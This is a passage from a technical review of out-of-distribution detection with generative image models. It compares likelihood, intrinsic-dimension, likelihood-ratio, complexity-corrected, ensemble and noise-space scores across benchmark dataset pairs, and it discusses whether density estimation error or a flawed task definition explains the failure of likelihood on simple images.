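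- For a normalizing flow, they take the matrix of derivatives of the map from noise to image. Its singular values measure how far the image moves when the noise changes in each of $D$ independent directions. They count the values above a cutoff $\tau$, since the others correspond to directions that the flow has almost flattened.
- For a diffusion model, they add a little noise to the image many times and record the direction in which the model would push each noisy copy back. Near a thin set, these corrections point straight towards it. The number of independent corrections estimates how many directions lead off the set, and subtracting it from $D$ gives the LID.

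The results depend heavily on the cutoff, which they set by matching the model's average LID on 80 training images to an estimate from local principal component analysis, a standard method. With CIFAR-10 as the training set and SVHN as the out-distribution, this cutoff gave an AUROC of 0.936, while two fixed cutoffs gave 0.730 and 0.737.

The detector has two thresholds. It flags an image if its likelihood is low, or if its likelihood is high but its LID is low. The table gives AUROCs for a spline flow, which uses more flexible coupling layers than Glow, and for a diffusion model.

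| Training set | Out-distribution | Flow, likelihood | Flow, two thresholds | Diffusion, likelihood | Diffusion, two thresholds |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.073 | 0.951 | 0.240 | 0.912 |
| FashionMNIST | Omniglot | 0.085 | 0.864 | 0.952 | 0.959 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.063 | 0.936 | 0.064 | 0.944 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.391 | 0.655 | 0.360 | 0.648 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.987 | 0.987 | 0.996 | 0.996 |

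The two-threshold figures somewhat overstate how well the detector would work in practice. For each false-alarm rate, the AUROC calculation uses the pair of thresholds that catches the most OOD images, but someone deploying the detector would have to choose the pair without seeing those images. In the last row, the calculation can switch the LID test off, so adding the second threshold can never lower the AUROC. The large gains on SVHN and MNIST are still hard to explain unless the model's density is concentrated in fewer directions around these images.

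Kamkari and colleagues do think the models' density is wrong. They find it extremely plausible that CIFAR-10 and SVHN have no images in common, so they expect the true density to be close to zero on SVHN's house numbers. Yet they reject Zhang and colleagues' explanation that the models fit the data poorly, because the models' likelihoods also fail to separate OOD images from images the models generated. A model's density is exact for its own samples, so poor fit can't explain that failure. But the result doesn't show how the true density ranks house numbers, because a model's own distribution includes any density it wrongly places on them.

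The same measurements cast doubt on the models' overall fit. A perfect model would give generated and test images similar likelihoods, but the images these models generate almost always have lower likelihoods than both the test images and the OOD images. One suggested explanation is that a flow learns too wide a distribution of fine detail. Its fine-detail noise variables seem to take values very close to zero for real images, whereas sampling draws them with a standard deviation of 1.

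However, the detector's success does not show that the model's density is wrong. A narrow ridge of high density around simple images would produce a low LID whether the ridge existed in the true distribution or only in the model.

### Data on a thin surface

If photographs lie on a surface of lower dimension than pixel space, no ordinary density over pixel space can describe them. Suppose the data fill a line segment in a plane. The segment has no area, so an ordinary density can't put any probability on it. A model can raise its likelihood without limit by concentrating its probability closer to the segment, so no best density exists. Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem think images probably do lie on such a surface, and they note that their decomposition then does not directly apply. They point to injective flows, which spread density over a surface within image space rather than over the whole space.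 Injective flows trained on FashionMNIST can give MNIST lower likelihoods than FashionMNIST, and Caterini and Loaiza-Ganem conjecture that entropy affects these models less.

A little blur restores an ordinary density and shows what is at stake. Spread the data with Gaussian noise of standard deviation $\varepsilon$. On a surface of dimension $m$ in a space of dimension $D$, the density is then proportional to $\varepsilon^{-(D-m)}$. If the training distribution includes a simple kind of image of dimension $m_{\text{s}}$ with a share $\delta$ of the probability, alongside complex images of dimension $m_{\text{c}}$, the ratio of the simple images' density to that of the complex ones is proportional to

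$$\delta\,\varepsilon^{-(m_{\text{c}}-m_{\text{s}})}.$$

As the blur shrinks, this grows without limit for any $\delta$ above zero. If $\delta$ is zero and the simple images are a distance $r$ from the rest, their density instead shrinks like $e^{-r^2/2\varepsilon^2}$, faster than any power of $\varepsilon$. The true ranking thus depends only on whether the simple images can occur, and the surface widens the gap in density either way.

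The objection is weaker for digital images, which have probabilities rather than densities and show the same reversal under PixelCNN. Their entropy is finite, and the decomposition holds with sums in place of integrals.

### Do simple images have high true density?

Diffusion models learn to remove noise, whereas PixelCNN learns to predict pixels in order. If diffusion models also gave high density to simple images, that would at least show that the pattern does not depend on one kind of network. In *Diffusion Models as Cartoonists*, Karczewski, Heinonen and Garg (2024) searched for the images to which diffusion models give the highest density. A diffusion model usually generates an image by removing noise in small random steps. They followed this process down to a chosen noise level, then continued without randomness. If the data were Gaussian, this method would produce the most probable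 clean image given the starting point. For photographs the method is only approximate, but on CIFAR-10 every image it found had a higher likelihood than all 512 ordinary samples drawn from the same starting point.

The resulting images look nothing like the training data. Dropping the randomness early gives blank images, at moderate noise levels cartoon-like drawings, and late blurry pictures. None of the training sets contains cartoons. Karczewski and colleagues also blurred test photographs of faces and found that blurring always raised the likelihood, and that stronger blur raised it more. Across 1,344 such images, likelihood had a 97% correlation with compressed file size. The set included seven strengths of blur, and blurring changes both likelihood and file size, so the correlation may be weaker among unaltered photographs.

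These densities are the models' own estimates, so a cartoon that ordinary sampling never produces could lie in another narrow region where the estimated density is too high. The finding extends the pattern to another family of models but does not show whether it holds for the true distribution of photographs.

Guth, Kadkhodaie and Simoncelli (2025), in *Learning normalized image densities via dual score matching*, come closer to that question because they study images that do belong to the dataset. Their network outputs a log-density directly. They train its gradient with respect to the image to remove noise, as in a diffusion model, and its gradient with respect to the noise level to keep the densities at different levels consistent. The distribution is almost exactly Gaussian at very high noise, which fixes the overall scale. On 64 × 64 colour ImageNet images, the model averages 3.36 bits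 per dimension, compared with 3.81 for Glow and 2.99 for TarFlow, a newer flow. Differences in image preparation can shift such figures by half a bit or more.

They then scored 50,000 greyscale test images. The images with the highest density show small objects on blank backgrounds, and those with the lowest are full of dense texture. The densities differ by a factor of up to about $10^{14000}$. Both kinds of image appear in the same test set, so the regions they come from must hold broadly comparable amounts of probability. The textured images must therefore occupy a volume larger by nearly the same factor.

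Guth and colleagues trained pairs of networks on separate halves of the data to test whether the log-densities depend on the training sample. Networks trained on few images disagreed completely, but those trained on 100,000 images each gave almost the same log-density to every image. Finite-sample error is therefore small for images of this kind, though the networks needed the most data to agree on the most probable images. Guth and colleagues add that agreement does not prove accuracy, since both networks could share a bias. The comparison also did not include images from outside ImageNet, where shared bias is most suspected.

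For simple images that do occur in a dataset, there is an argument that needs no network. Suppose that they make up a share $w$ of the distribution and that some lossless compressor stores them in $L$ bits each on average. The true distribution gives each of them at least $w$ times its probability within the group, so their average negative log-probability is at most

$$L+\log_2\frac1w.$$

If $w$ is 1%, the second term is under 7 bits for the whole image. Easily compressed images therefore have a high true likelihood even if they make up only a small part of a dataset, and a perfect model would rank them above most of the dataset's textured images. An aeroplane in a clear sky is a plausible example in CIFAR-10.

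A very high likelihood for a simple image is therefore not in itself evidence of model error, since the true distribution also tends to give simple images high likelihoods. But this reasoning applies only to images that occur in the data, and house numbers do not. A network that learns from aeroplanes that smooth regions are easy to predict will also predict the smooth regions of a house number. The dispute is over whether the true distribution extends to house numbers too.

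Guth and colleagues also measured dimension, using the error left after optimally removing a given amount of noise. Probable images had low-dimensional neighbourhoods, while those of improbable images were nearly full-dimensional, which fits the link Kamkari and colleagues draw between density and volume. But the pattern appears among ImageNet photographs, so a detector that flags high likelihood with low LID would tend to flag the simplest members of the training distribution too. The dimension also changed with the amount of noise, which counts against a simple version of the manifold hypothesis, in which all photographs lie on one surface of fixed dimension.

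### Why tabular data rarely show the effect

Likelihood works much better on tables of measurements than on images. In *Why Does Counterintuitive Likelihood Behavior Rarely Emerge in Tabular Anomaly Detection?*, Kim, Phee and Yoon (2026) trained NICE models, which are early flows with constant volume, on the normal rows of all 47 tabular datasets in ADBench, a standard benchmark for anomaly detection. Density scoring had an average AUROC of 0.858, while the best of the 13 other detectors they tried reached 0.836. They tuned every method on its average AUROC over the same datasets, so all these figures are somewhat optimistic.

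The flow's AUROC was below 0.5 on only one dataset, about yeast proteins, where it was 0.465 and eight of the other 13 detectors were also below chance. Kim and colleagues do not count even this as a case of the effect. Their definition requires that most of the other detectors beat the flow, and that each of those does so by a clear margin. This is very strict, because a single detector that is barely better than the flow rules out a case. Their conclusion does not depend on this strictness, however, because counting the yeast dataset would add only one case in 47.

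The first of their two reasons is that tables have fewer dimensions, mostly under 100 columns, against 3,072 values in a CIFAR-10 image. They prove that if the coordinates are independent and the entropy condition for a reversal holds, a lower bound on the likelihood gap falls in proportion to the number of dimensions. The gap itself need not fall with its lower bound, but they also bound it from above under a stronger condition on each dimension.

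To test this on images, they used independent component analysis to represent each image as a list of roughly independent components, then trained RealNVP on different numbers of components. The table gives the AUROCs.

| Training set | Out-distribution | 1,024 components | 256 components | 30 components |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.231 | 0.298 | 0.314 |
| CIFAR-100 | SVHN | 0.084 | 0.204 | 0.349 |
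| CelebA | SVHN | 0.121 | 0.275 | 0.471 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.992 | 0.949 | 0.852 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-100 | 0.993 | 0.914 | 0.862 |

Removing components moves every result towards 0.5, but none crosses it. Dimension seems to amplify one dataset's advantage over the other without determining which dataset has it. The same is true of the nested Gaussians with variances of 1 and 0.25, where the exact density has an AUROC of 0.295 in one dimension, 0.020 in ten and 0.00014 in thirty. If the anomalies in tables were concentrated like the narrower Gaussian, thirty columns would be more than enough to produce an AUROC near zero. The benchmark's anomalies are probably not simpler than the normal rows in the way that house numbers are simpler than photographs.

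The second reason is that columns in a table are less closely related than neighbouring pixels. Kim and colleagues measure this by dividing an estimate of the data's intrinsic dimension by the number of columns or pixel values. The ratio is at most 2% for the four image datasets they list and between 39% and 81% for the four tables listed with them. They add that the ratio was below 50% for 82% of the 28 tables on which the flow was not among the two best detectors. Without the corresponding share for the other 19 tables, it is hard to tell from this whether a low ratio causes poor results. The explanation does fit the earlier evidence that flows gain most of their likelihood on images by predicting pixels from their neighbours.

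Normalizing flows trained by likelihood can detect out-of-distribution inputs in tabular data, so neither the training method nor the model class fails at detection in general. This doesn't settle whether density estimation error or a flawed task definition explains the failure on images, because a flow may estimate a density more accurately in 20 dimensions than in the many more dimensions of an image, and the out-distributions also differ in kind.

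### Changing the entropy on purpose

If the low entropy of house-number images causes the reversal, adding noise to them should undo it. In *Mitigating the Likelihood Paradox in Flow-based OOD Detection*, Kim and Yoon (2026) added Gaussian noise to SVHN images only and scored them with Glow models trained on CIFAR-10 and CelebA. The AUROC rose steadily as the noise increased and approached 1 once the noise's standard deviation passed about 0.01, with pixel values scaled from 0 to 1.

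A rough calculation from the entropy decomposition puts the change at the same place. A standard deviation of 0.01 is 2.56 brightness levels, and Gaussian noise of that size has an entropy of

$$\log_2\!\big(2.56\sqrt{2\pi e}\big)\approx3.40\ \text{bits per dimension}.$$

An image with independent noise added has at least as much entropy as the noise. The noisy house numbers must therefore average at least 3.40 bits per dimension under any model, about the same as CIFAR-10 test images under the 2018 Glow. The experiment confirms that the house numbers' advantage comes from their smoothness at the level of single pixels. It can't show whether the original advantage was an error, because the same limit would apply to a perfect density.

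In practice, it isn't known in advance which images to disturb, so Kim and Yoon use a second network, a ResNet-152 classifier trained on ImageNet, to set the amount of noise for each image. They compare the classifier's internal features for the test image with those for every training image and take the highest cosine similarity, $\lambda$. They then add noise with standard deviation $(1-\lambda)\alpha$, where $\alpha$ is a constant, and score the result with the flow. Less familiar images therefore receive more noise. They call the method Semantic Proportional Entropy Manipulation (SPEM). In a variant, the flow receives only the noise. The table gives AUROCs with a residual flow, another invertible model.

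| Training set | Out-distribution | Likelihood | SPEM | Noise only | Similarity alone |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.026 | 0.992 | 0.994 | 0.995 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.635 | 0.983 | 0.988 | 0.989 |
| FashionMNIST | MNIST | 0.880 | 0.921 | 0.944 | 0.945 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.997 | 1.000 | 1.000 | 1.000 |

Kim and Yoon interpret the success of the noise-only variant as a sign that entropy, not content, determines a flow's likelihoods. A simpler explanation is that stronger noise has a lower likelihood, so the flow's score only reflects the similarity that set the noise level. Similarity alone matches or beats SPEM on nine of the ten pairs they tested, and they do not claim that SPEM outperforms similarity alone.

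They also ran a test in which similarity carried less information, drawing $\lambda$ at random from two overlapping distributions. With SVHN as the training set and CIFAR-10 as the out-distribution, this artificial similarity alone had an AUROC of 0.759, while SPEM reached 0.816, so the flow improved detection. But without noise, the flow's likelihood has an AUROC of 0.997 on that pair, which means the noise had destroyed most of what the flow could contribute.

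The third row of the table is more relevant to the dispute. The residual flow ranks most clothing above digits, with an AUROC of 0.880, whereas the spline flow that Kamkari and colleagues trained on FashionMNIST scored 0.073 against the same digits. Kim and Yoon enlarged the images slightly and copied them into three colour channels, but a fixed conversion does not change the images' probabilities if it keeps different images different. The true distribution can rank digits only one way, so at least one of the two flows' rankings is badly wrong.

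## What corrected scores and learned features show about the cause

From 2018 onwards, researchers proposed detection scores that correct a model's likelihood for whatever they thought was distorting it, and some replaced the pixels with features from a pretrained network. Many of these methods work on pairs of datasets where density scoring fails badly. Their success usually doesn't show why density scoring failed, because most of them could work whether the model's density was right or wrong.

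### Comparing two likelihoods

The largest family of repairs scores an input by a likelihood ratio,

$$\Lambda(x)=\log p_\theta(x)-\log r(x),$$

and flags the input when the value is low. The second distribution, $r$, is the background model. An invertible change of description leaves the ratio unchanged, because the same determinant divides both densities and cancels. The ratio therefore escapes Le Lan and Dinh's constructions. This guarantee covers two fixed distributions. Networks retrained on the new description may learn different densities, and the ratio between them can then change.

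By the Neyman–Pearson lemma, no score detects an out-distribution $q$ better than the ratio $p/q$, where $p$ is the in-distribution density. Dividing $p$ by a background model's density $r$ gives the same ranking if $r=q$ or if $r$ is a mixture $wp+(1-w)q$ with $w<1$, because $r/p=w+(1-w)\,q/p$ rises with $q/p$. So including some in-distribution images in the background data is harmless in principle.

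A background that doesn't resemble the out-distribution can make the ratio useless, even when both densities are exact. Let $p$ be the standard Gaussian in 3,072 dimensions and let $q$, as before, have a variance of 0.25 in every coordinate. If the background $r$ has a variance of 4, then $\Lambda(x)$ is a constant minus $\tfrac38\|x\|^2$. The ratio then ranks inputs exactly as $p$ does, so nearly every sample from $q$ still scores higher than nearly every in-distribution sample. Choosing $r$ means guessing the out-distribution, and density scoring is the special case where the guess is uniform.

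### Corrupted data as the background

In *Likelihood Ratios for Out-of-Distribution Detection*, Ren, Liu and colleagues (2019) trained an LSTM, an autoregressive network for sequences, on genomes from known classes of bacteria and tried to use its likelihood to flag DNA sequences from classes discovered later. Likelihood had an AUROC of only 0.626. It depended heavily on GC-content, the share of a sequence's letters that are G or C, which ranges from 16.5% to 75% across bacteria.

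They assume that an input consists of a background part $x_B$ and a semantic part $x_S$, which are independent, so that $p(x)=p(x_B)\,p(x_S)$. To model the background alone, they train a second network of the same design on corrupted copies of the training data. Each letter or pixel value has a probability $\mu$, usually between 0.1 and 0.2, of changing to a random other value. This should destroy the semantic patterns and preserve the general statistics. If both networks model the background equally well, its contribution cancels:

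$$\Lambda(x)\approx\log p_\theta(x_S)-\log r(x_S).$$

The cancellation is only approximate. On a plain black background, the original network can predict the next pixel with near certainty, but a network that has perfectly learned the data corrupted with $\mu=0.1$ gives the correct value a probability of only about 0.9. Each such pixel adds about 0.15 bits to the ratio, so an image with 200 more background pixels gains about 30 bits.

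Ren and colleagues report that the ratio achieved the best results on their genome benchmark and significantly outperformed likelihood on images. They train the background model only on corrupted in-distribution data. *The Signal in the Noise* objects that ratio methods need a background model trained on OOD data, which is not true of this one. Choosing $\mu$ does use knowledge of out-distributions, however. Ren and colleagues tuned it on NotMNIST letters for clothing against digits, and on greyscale CIFAR-10 images for CIFAR-10 against SVHN. They add that simulated OOD data can be used instead.

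The background explanation fits the task-definition account, since even a perfect model would include the irrelevant factor $p(x_B)$. But if digits could never occur among the clothing images, the true $p(x_S)$ would be zero for a digit, and so would its likelihood, whatever the background. On the error account, the ratio is needed only because the model gives the semantic part too much probability.

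### Compressed size as the background

The complexity correction that Serrà and colleagues proposed is also a likelihood ratio. Their score is

$$S(x)=-\frac{\log_2 p_\theta(x)}{D}-L(x),$$

where $L(x)$ is the size of the losslessly compressed image in bits per dimension, and high values suggest an OOD input. A code of length $D\,L(x)$ corresponds to a probability of $r(x)=2^{-D\,L(x)}$. For any uniquely decodable code these probabilities sum to at most one, so the compressor acts as a background model for images in general.

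The following invented values, in bits per dimension, show how the correction can reverse a ranking. A model trained on CIFAR-10 scores a smooth image, such as a house number on a plain wall, and a textured one, such as a dog on grass.

| | Smooth image | Textured image |
|---|---|---|
| Negative log-likelihood | 2.4 | 3.5 |
| Compressed size | 2.8 | 4.3 |
| Corrected score $S$ | −0.4 | −0.8 |

Density scoring ranks the house number as more normal by 1.1 bits per dimension, or about 3,380 bits. But the model saves 0.8 bits per dimension over the compressor on the dog and only 0.4 on the house number, so the corrected score $S$ ranks the dog as more normal by about 1,230 bits. This reversal depends on the compressor. If it had needed 3.3 bits per dimension for the house number, $S$ would have been −0.9 and the house number would still have ranked as more normal. One rule that Serrà and colleagues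 suggest is to flag an input when $S$ is positive, which would accept both images.

With FLIF, a stronger compressor than PNG, the correction raised Glow's AUROC for CIFAR-10 against SVHN from 0.083 to 0.950. The AUROC also rose from 0.024 to 1.000 on single-colour images and from 0.609 to 0.931 on traffic signs. On CIFAR-100, whose complexity barely differs from CIFAR-10's, it rose from 0.582 to 0.736 with Glow but only from 0.526 to 0.535 with PixelCNN++. Part of Glow's gain may not reflect OOD detection, because each test set was compared with CIFAR-10's training images, and the corrected score separated even CIFAR-10's own test images from these with an AUROC of 0.618.

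*Likelihood-based Out-of-Distribution Detection with Denoising Diffusion Probabilistic Models* applies the correction to diffusion models and reports results comparable to those of the best detectors based on generative models.

If density estimation error is the cause, the compressor may help because it also assigns too much probability to simple images, which cancels the model's excess. But the compressor may instead help by supplying a plausible out-distribution in which simple images are common. That explanation fits a flawed task definition and doesn't require the model to be wrong.

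A network trained on a broad collection of photographs can also serve as the background. Schirrmeister and colleagues used the likelihood ratio between a Glow trained on CIFAR-10 and a Glow trained on 80 Million Tiny Images. This assumes that OOD inputs resemble images from the web. The two models assign similar likelihoods to an image's local detail, so most of that detail cancels, and the ratio mostly reflects what the first model learned specifically about CIFAR-10. On the error account, the ratio removes a bias shared by both networks, while on the task-definition account it replaces the implicit uniform background with a realistic one. CIFAR-10 comes from Tiny Images, but by the mixture argument this overlap need not hurt detection.

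### Regret, disagreement and several statistics at once

Likelihood regret avoids choosing a background in advance. As *The Signal in the Noise* describes the method, which Xiao, Yan and Amit introduced in 2020 for VAEs, the detector fine-tunes the model on the single test image and measures how much its likelihood rises:

$$R(x)=\log p_{\theta(x)}(x)-\log p_\theta(x).$$

Here $\theta(x)$ stands for the parameters after the extra training steps. The assumption is that the model already fits in-distribution images about as well as it can but can still improve on others. A smooth image takes few bits to encode both before and after fine-tuning, so the effect of its simplicity on the score largely cancels.

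Regret is still a ratio. There are only finitely many digital images, so the values $p_{\theta(x)}(x)$ have a finite sum, and dividing by this sum turns them into a probability distribution. This distribution is the implicit background, and it gives higher probability to images that the model could quickly learn to fit. A high regret shows that training left room for improvement on an image, as expected if training never included such images. It doesn't show that the original likelihood was too high, and fine-tuning raises that likelihood further. Regret is compatible with the error account as a sign of poor fit, and with the task-definition account as a comparison with a better alternative.

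The ensemble score of Choi and colleagues is an estimate of the Watanabe–Akaike information criterion (WAIC):

$$\mathrm{WAIC}(x)=\mathbb{E}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)]-\operatorname{Var}_\theta[\log p_\theta(x)].$$

The score is the average log-likelihood across several separately trained models minus the variance. Low values suggest an OOD input, on the assumption that models disagree more about such inputs. This correction is the one most closely tied to the estimation-error explanation, because if every model matched the true density, the variance would be zero and the score would reduce to the log-density. The score still depends on the choice of coordinates, since changing them shifts every model's log-likelihood for a given input by the same amount, which alters the average but not the variance. Switching from nats to bits can also change the ranking of inputs, because the variance is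 in squared units and the average is not.

Density of states estimation (DoSE), which Morningstar and colleagues published in 2021, examines several statistics of the model. For flows these are the log-likelihood and its two components, the noise density and the log-determinant. The method estimates a one-dimensional density $\hat k_j$ for each statistic $T_j$ from training images and adds up the results:

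$$\mathrm{DoSE}(x)=\sum_j\log\hat k_j(T_j(x)).$$

DoSE extends the typicality test to several statistics, treating both unusually high and unusually low values as evidence that an input is OOD. It assumes that an OOD input has an unusual value of at least one statistic. DoSE can therefore detect house numbers if their likelihood is unusual, whether the model estimated that likelihood wrongly or the true distribution also assigns it.

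### The repairs compared on the same models

*Resultant* applies several of these scores to VAEs. The table gives AUROCs, with the training set named first in each pair. Density scoring fails on the first four pairs but not on the last.

| Score | CIFAR-10, SVHN | FashionMNIST, MNIST | CelebA, CIFAR-10 | CIFAR-100, SVHN | SVHN, CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Likelihood | 0.249 | 0.235 | 0.278 | 0.077 | 0.999 |
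| Ratio to corrupted-data model | 0.298 | 0.961 | 0.678 | 0.246 | 0.979 |
| Complexity correction (PNG) | 0.757 | 0.990 | 0.759 | 0.732 | 0.993 |
| Likelihood regret | 0.855 | 0.967 | 0.705 | 0.349 | 0.948 |
| WAIC | 0.943 | 0.866 | 0.455 | 0.659 | 0.969 |

Ren and colleagues' likelihood ratio almost solves the problem for digits but hardly helps with house numbers (SVHN). Its denominator comes from a model trained on corrupted photographs, which are a poor stand-in for house numbers, so the denominator may be wrong. Likelihood regret detects SVHN images well when the model was trained on CIFAR-10 but poorly when it was trained on CIFAR-100, although the two training sets look much alike. A difference between the true distributions of these photographs seems unlikely to explain such a large change.

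*The Signal in the Noise* repeats part of the comparison using flow matching, which fits a continuous flow by training a network to predict the direction from noise to image. The last column gives the results of the paper's own test, SITN, described below.

| Training set | Out-distribution | Likelihood | Complexity | WAIC | DoSE | SITN |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.105 | 0.782 | 0.332 | 0.802 | 0.946 |
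| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.496 | 0.615 | 0.450 | 0.432 | 0.671 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.980 | 0.729 | 0.745 | 0.984 | 0.986 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.999 | 0.884 | 0.736 | 0.997 | 0.996 |
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.728 | 0.224 | 0.609 | 0.717 | 0.910 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.179 | 0.077 | 0.449 | 0.776 | 0.986 |

The complexity correction improves detection for the CIFAR-10 model but worsens it for the CelebA model on both out-distributions. With VAEs trained on CelebA, the same correction had an AUROC of 0.759 on CIFAR-10, compared with 0.224 for the flow here. The corrected score ranks house numbers above faces, so the flow must save more over PNG on house numbers, even though it was trained on faces. This could happen if PNG exploits smoothness less fully than the flow does, so that subtracting the file size removes only part of the advantage smooth images have. Whatever the reason, a general-purpose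 compressor doesn't reliably measure the part of the likelihood that the correction is meant to remove.

WAIC reached 0.943 on SVHN with *Resultant*'s VAEs but 0.332 with flow matching, and Wang and colleagues had obtained 0.14 with VAEs. In the flow-matching ensemble, the variances for CIFAR-10 and SVHN images overlapped almost completely. *The Signal in the Noise* suggests that flow matching gives more stable likelihoods than Glow. If so, the five models agree and still give SVHN images likelihoods too high for density scoring to work. The models would agree in this way if they shared a bias, but also if they had learned the true density.

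### Testing the noise instead of the density

SITN ("Signal in the Noise") maps an image back to the flow's noise space and checks whether the resulting vector $z$ looks like a draw from a standard Gaussian, without using the likelihood. The 3,072 entries of such a draw are independent samples from the same one-dimensional Gaussian, so a single image is enough for a statistical test.

One part of the test compares the entries, sorted from smallest to largest, with the normal distribution function $\Phi$, using the Anderson–Darling statistic

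$$S_{\mathrm{AD}}=-D-\sum_{i=1}^{D}\frac{2i-1}{D}\Big[\ln\Phi(z_{(i)})+\ln\big(1-\Phi(z_{(D+1-i)})\big)\Big].$$

The first statistic is large when the entries of $z$ have the wrong mean, variance or shape of distribution. The second, $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$, detects correlations between entries using the power spectrum of $z$, which measures how strongly the vector varies at each frequency. $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ is the standard deviation of the spectrum divided by its mean. It is about 1 for Gaussian white noise and higher when a few frequencies dominate. The final score is the larger of the two statistics' percentiles among in-distribution validation images.

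Unlike the other tests, $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ can detect when the values of a Gaussian vector have been sorted. Sorting doesn't change the vector's length, so neither density scoring nor the typicality test can detect it, even with a perfect model. The Anderson–Darling statistic misses it too, because the entries are still the same numbers. But the sorted vector is a smooth gradient with most of its power at low frequencies, which makes $S_{\mathrm{CV}}$ very large. This approach resembles the white noise test of Wang and colleagues, but uses a flow's noise vector instead of prediction errors.

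SITN was the best of the five scores on every pair except SVHN against CelebA, where it came within 0.003 of the best. On CIFAR-10 images altered by 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and compression, its average AUROC was 0.85, compared with 0.78 for DoSE, 0.69 for typicality and 0.59 for likelihood. Its weakest result was 0.60, on contrast changes. SITN also has a proven limit on its false-alarm rate, but the limit is loose at this scale. With 5,000 validation images and 95% confidence, it allows a rate up to about 15 percentage points above the target, though the measured rates were close to the target.

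The theoretical argument is that a flow preserves probability, so it must map the distribution of in-distribution images to Gaussian noise and cannot map a different distribution to the same noise. This holds for whole distributions but doesn't determine where a single OOD image goes. An unlikely region of image space maps to an equally unlikely region of noise space, which could still be a small patch of ordinary-looking noise. Le Lan and Dinh's construction follows a perfect flow with a map that leaves the Gaussian distribution unchanged but swaps the noise vectors of, for example, a house number and a dog. The combined flow is still perfect, but the test now gives each image the other's score.

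SITN therefore relies on how trained networks arrange images in noise space. Where it detected correlation most strongly, the noise had visible checkerboard patterns. Large plain backgrounds also left patches in the noise, even in ordinary CIFAR-10 images, which the test then wrongly flags. These patches are evidence of error in the flow, since a perfect flow would map CIFAR-10 images to Gaussian noise, but we can't tell from them whether the flow assigns too high a density to images of house numbers.

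### Density models on learned features

A more drastic fix is to model the density of an image's features instead of its pixels. A pretrained encoder $E$ turns each image into a feature vector, a generative model learns the density of these vectors for in-distribution images, and the detector scores a new image $x$ by $\log p_\theta(E(x))$. This assumes that OOD images have unusual features. Kirichenko and colleagues fitted a RealNVP to features from EfficientNet, an image classifier trained on ImageNet. The table compares the AUROCs with those of RealNVP on pixels.

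| Training set | Out-distribution | Pixels | Features |
|---|---|---|---|
| CelebA | CIFAR-10 | 0.677 | 1.000 |
| CelebA | SVHN | 0.063 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | CelebA | 0.560 | 1.000 |
| CIFAR-10 | SVHN | 0.060 | 0.733 |
| SVHN | CelebA | 0.990 | 1.000 |
| SVHN | CIFAR-10 | 0.984 | 1.000 |

The feature vectors have 1,792 entries, compared with 3,072 pixel values per image, so Kirichenko and colleagues argue that lower dimension alone can't explain the improvement. Kim and colleagues' experiments support this argument, since reducing images to as few as 30 components moved the AUROCs towards 0.5 but didn't reverse the ranking.

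The encoder's features contain no information about an image that its pixels lack, so the best possible detector that uses only the features cannot beat the best one that uses the pixels. The gain from using features must come from making the density easier to learn, as the error account would suggest, or from making low density a better sign of an OOD input, as the task-definition account would. The encoder has also learned from over a million labelled photographs which differences between images matter, and a flow trained only on CIFAR-10 pixels has not had that training.

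Ding, Aleksandrauskas and colleagues (2025), in *Revisiting Likelihood-Based Out-of-Distribution Detection by Modeling Representations*, take the success of this approach as a defence of density scoring. They argue that likelihood is not inherently flawed, that properties of image space make it fail, and that it works on pretrained features given a sufficiently good estimator. Their estimator is a diffusion model. To score a feature vector $z(0)$, they follow the deterministic path from features to noise and compute

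$$\log p_0(z(0))=\log p_1(z(1))+\int_0^1\nabla\cdot f_\theta(z(t),t)\,dt,$$

where $p_1$ is the noise density and the integral of the divergence plays the role of the log-determinant. On CIFAR-10 pixels, a diffusion model still gave SVHN higher likelihoods than CIFAR-10. On features from a ResNet-18 classifier trained on CIFAR-10, the order was correct.

In their main experiments, they train on ImageNet features and test against four other collections of photographs. They also test two simpler detectors. One measures a test vector's distance to its 50th-nearest training vector. The other, the residual, measures how much of the vector lies outside the main directions in which the training features vary. All three encoders below learned without labels and produce vectors with 768 entries. The first three results columns show AUROCs averaged over the four out-distributions.

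| Encoder | Diffusion likelihood | Nearest neighbours | Residual | Diffusion likelihood on iNaturalist |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MAE | 0.638 | 0.666 | 0.655 | 0.414 |
| DINO | 0.872 | 0.873 | 0.900 | 0.867 |
| DINOv2 | 0.932 | 0.931 | 0.922 | 0.993 |

On iNaturalist, a set of plant and animal photographs, the same kind of density model does worse than chance with the MAE encoder and almost perfectly with another. MAE learns by filling in missing parts of images, so its features may retain more of the local detail that causes problems in pixel space. The choice of detector matters much less than the choice of encoder, as Ding and colleagues also observe. They find the same pattern in detecting tumours in tissue images, where the diffusion likelihood had an AUROC of 0.894 with an encoder trained on tissue and 0.613 with DINO.

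These results support the claim that density scoring can work on suitable features. They are weaker evidence that its success depends on a good estimator, because nearest-neighbour distance, a much cruder estimate of density, does equally well.

### When a better density detects worse

In Li and colleagues' Gaussian mixture experiment, moving the fitted covariance matrices towards the identity worsened the fit to ImageNet features but improved detection, which seems to be evidence against density estimation error as the cause of detection failures.

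A small example shows how this can happen when the original density is exact. Suppose that one feature has a standard deviation of 10 and 100 others have a standard deviation of 0.1, all Gaussian with mean zero and independent. OOD inputs differ only in the first feature, whose mean is 20. The exact density ranks inputs by

$$\frac{x_1^2}{100}+\sum_{i=2}^{101}\frac{x_i^2}{0.01}.$$

Every feature contributes equally to the score on average, so random variation in the 100 irrelevant ones hides most of the shift, and the AUROC is about 0.58. With the identity as covariance, the score is the squared length of the vector, which the first feature dominates. The AUROC rises to 0.855, even though the model's average log-likelihood falls by about 228 nats.

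The wrong covariance doesn't help with every out-distribution. If OOD inputs have a mean of 1 in one of the small features, the exact density detects them almost perfectly, while the identity covariance gives an AUROC of about 0.51. Li and colleagues found a similar dependence on the out-distribution in real features. Keeping only the directions that best separated ImageNet from one out-distribution improved detection of it by more than 10 percentage points on average, but those directions worked worse on others.

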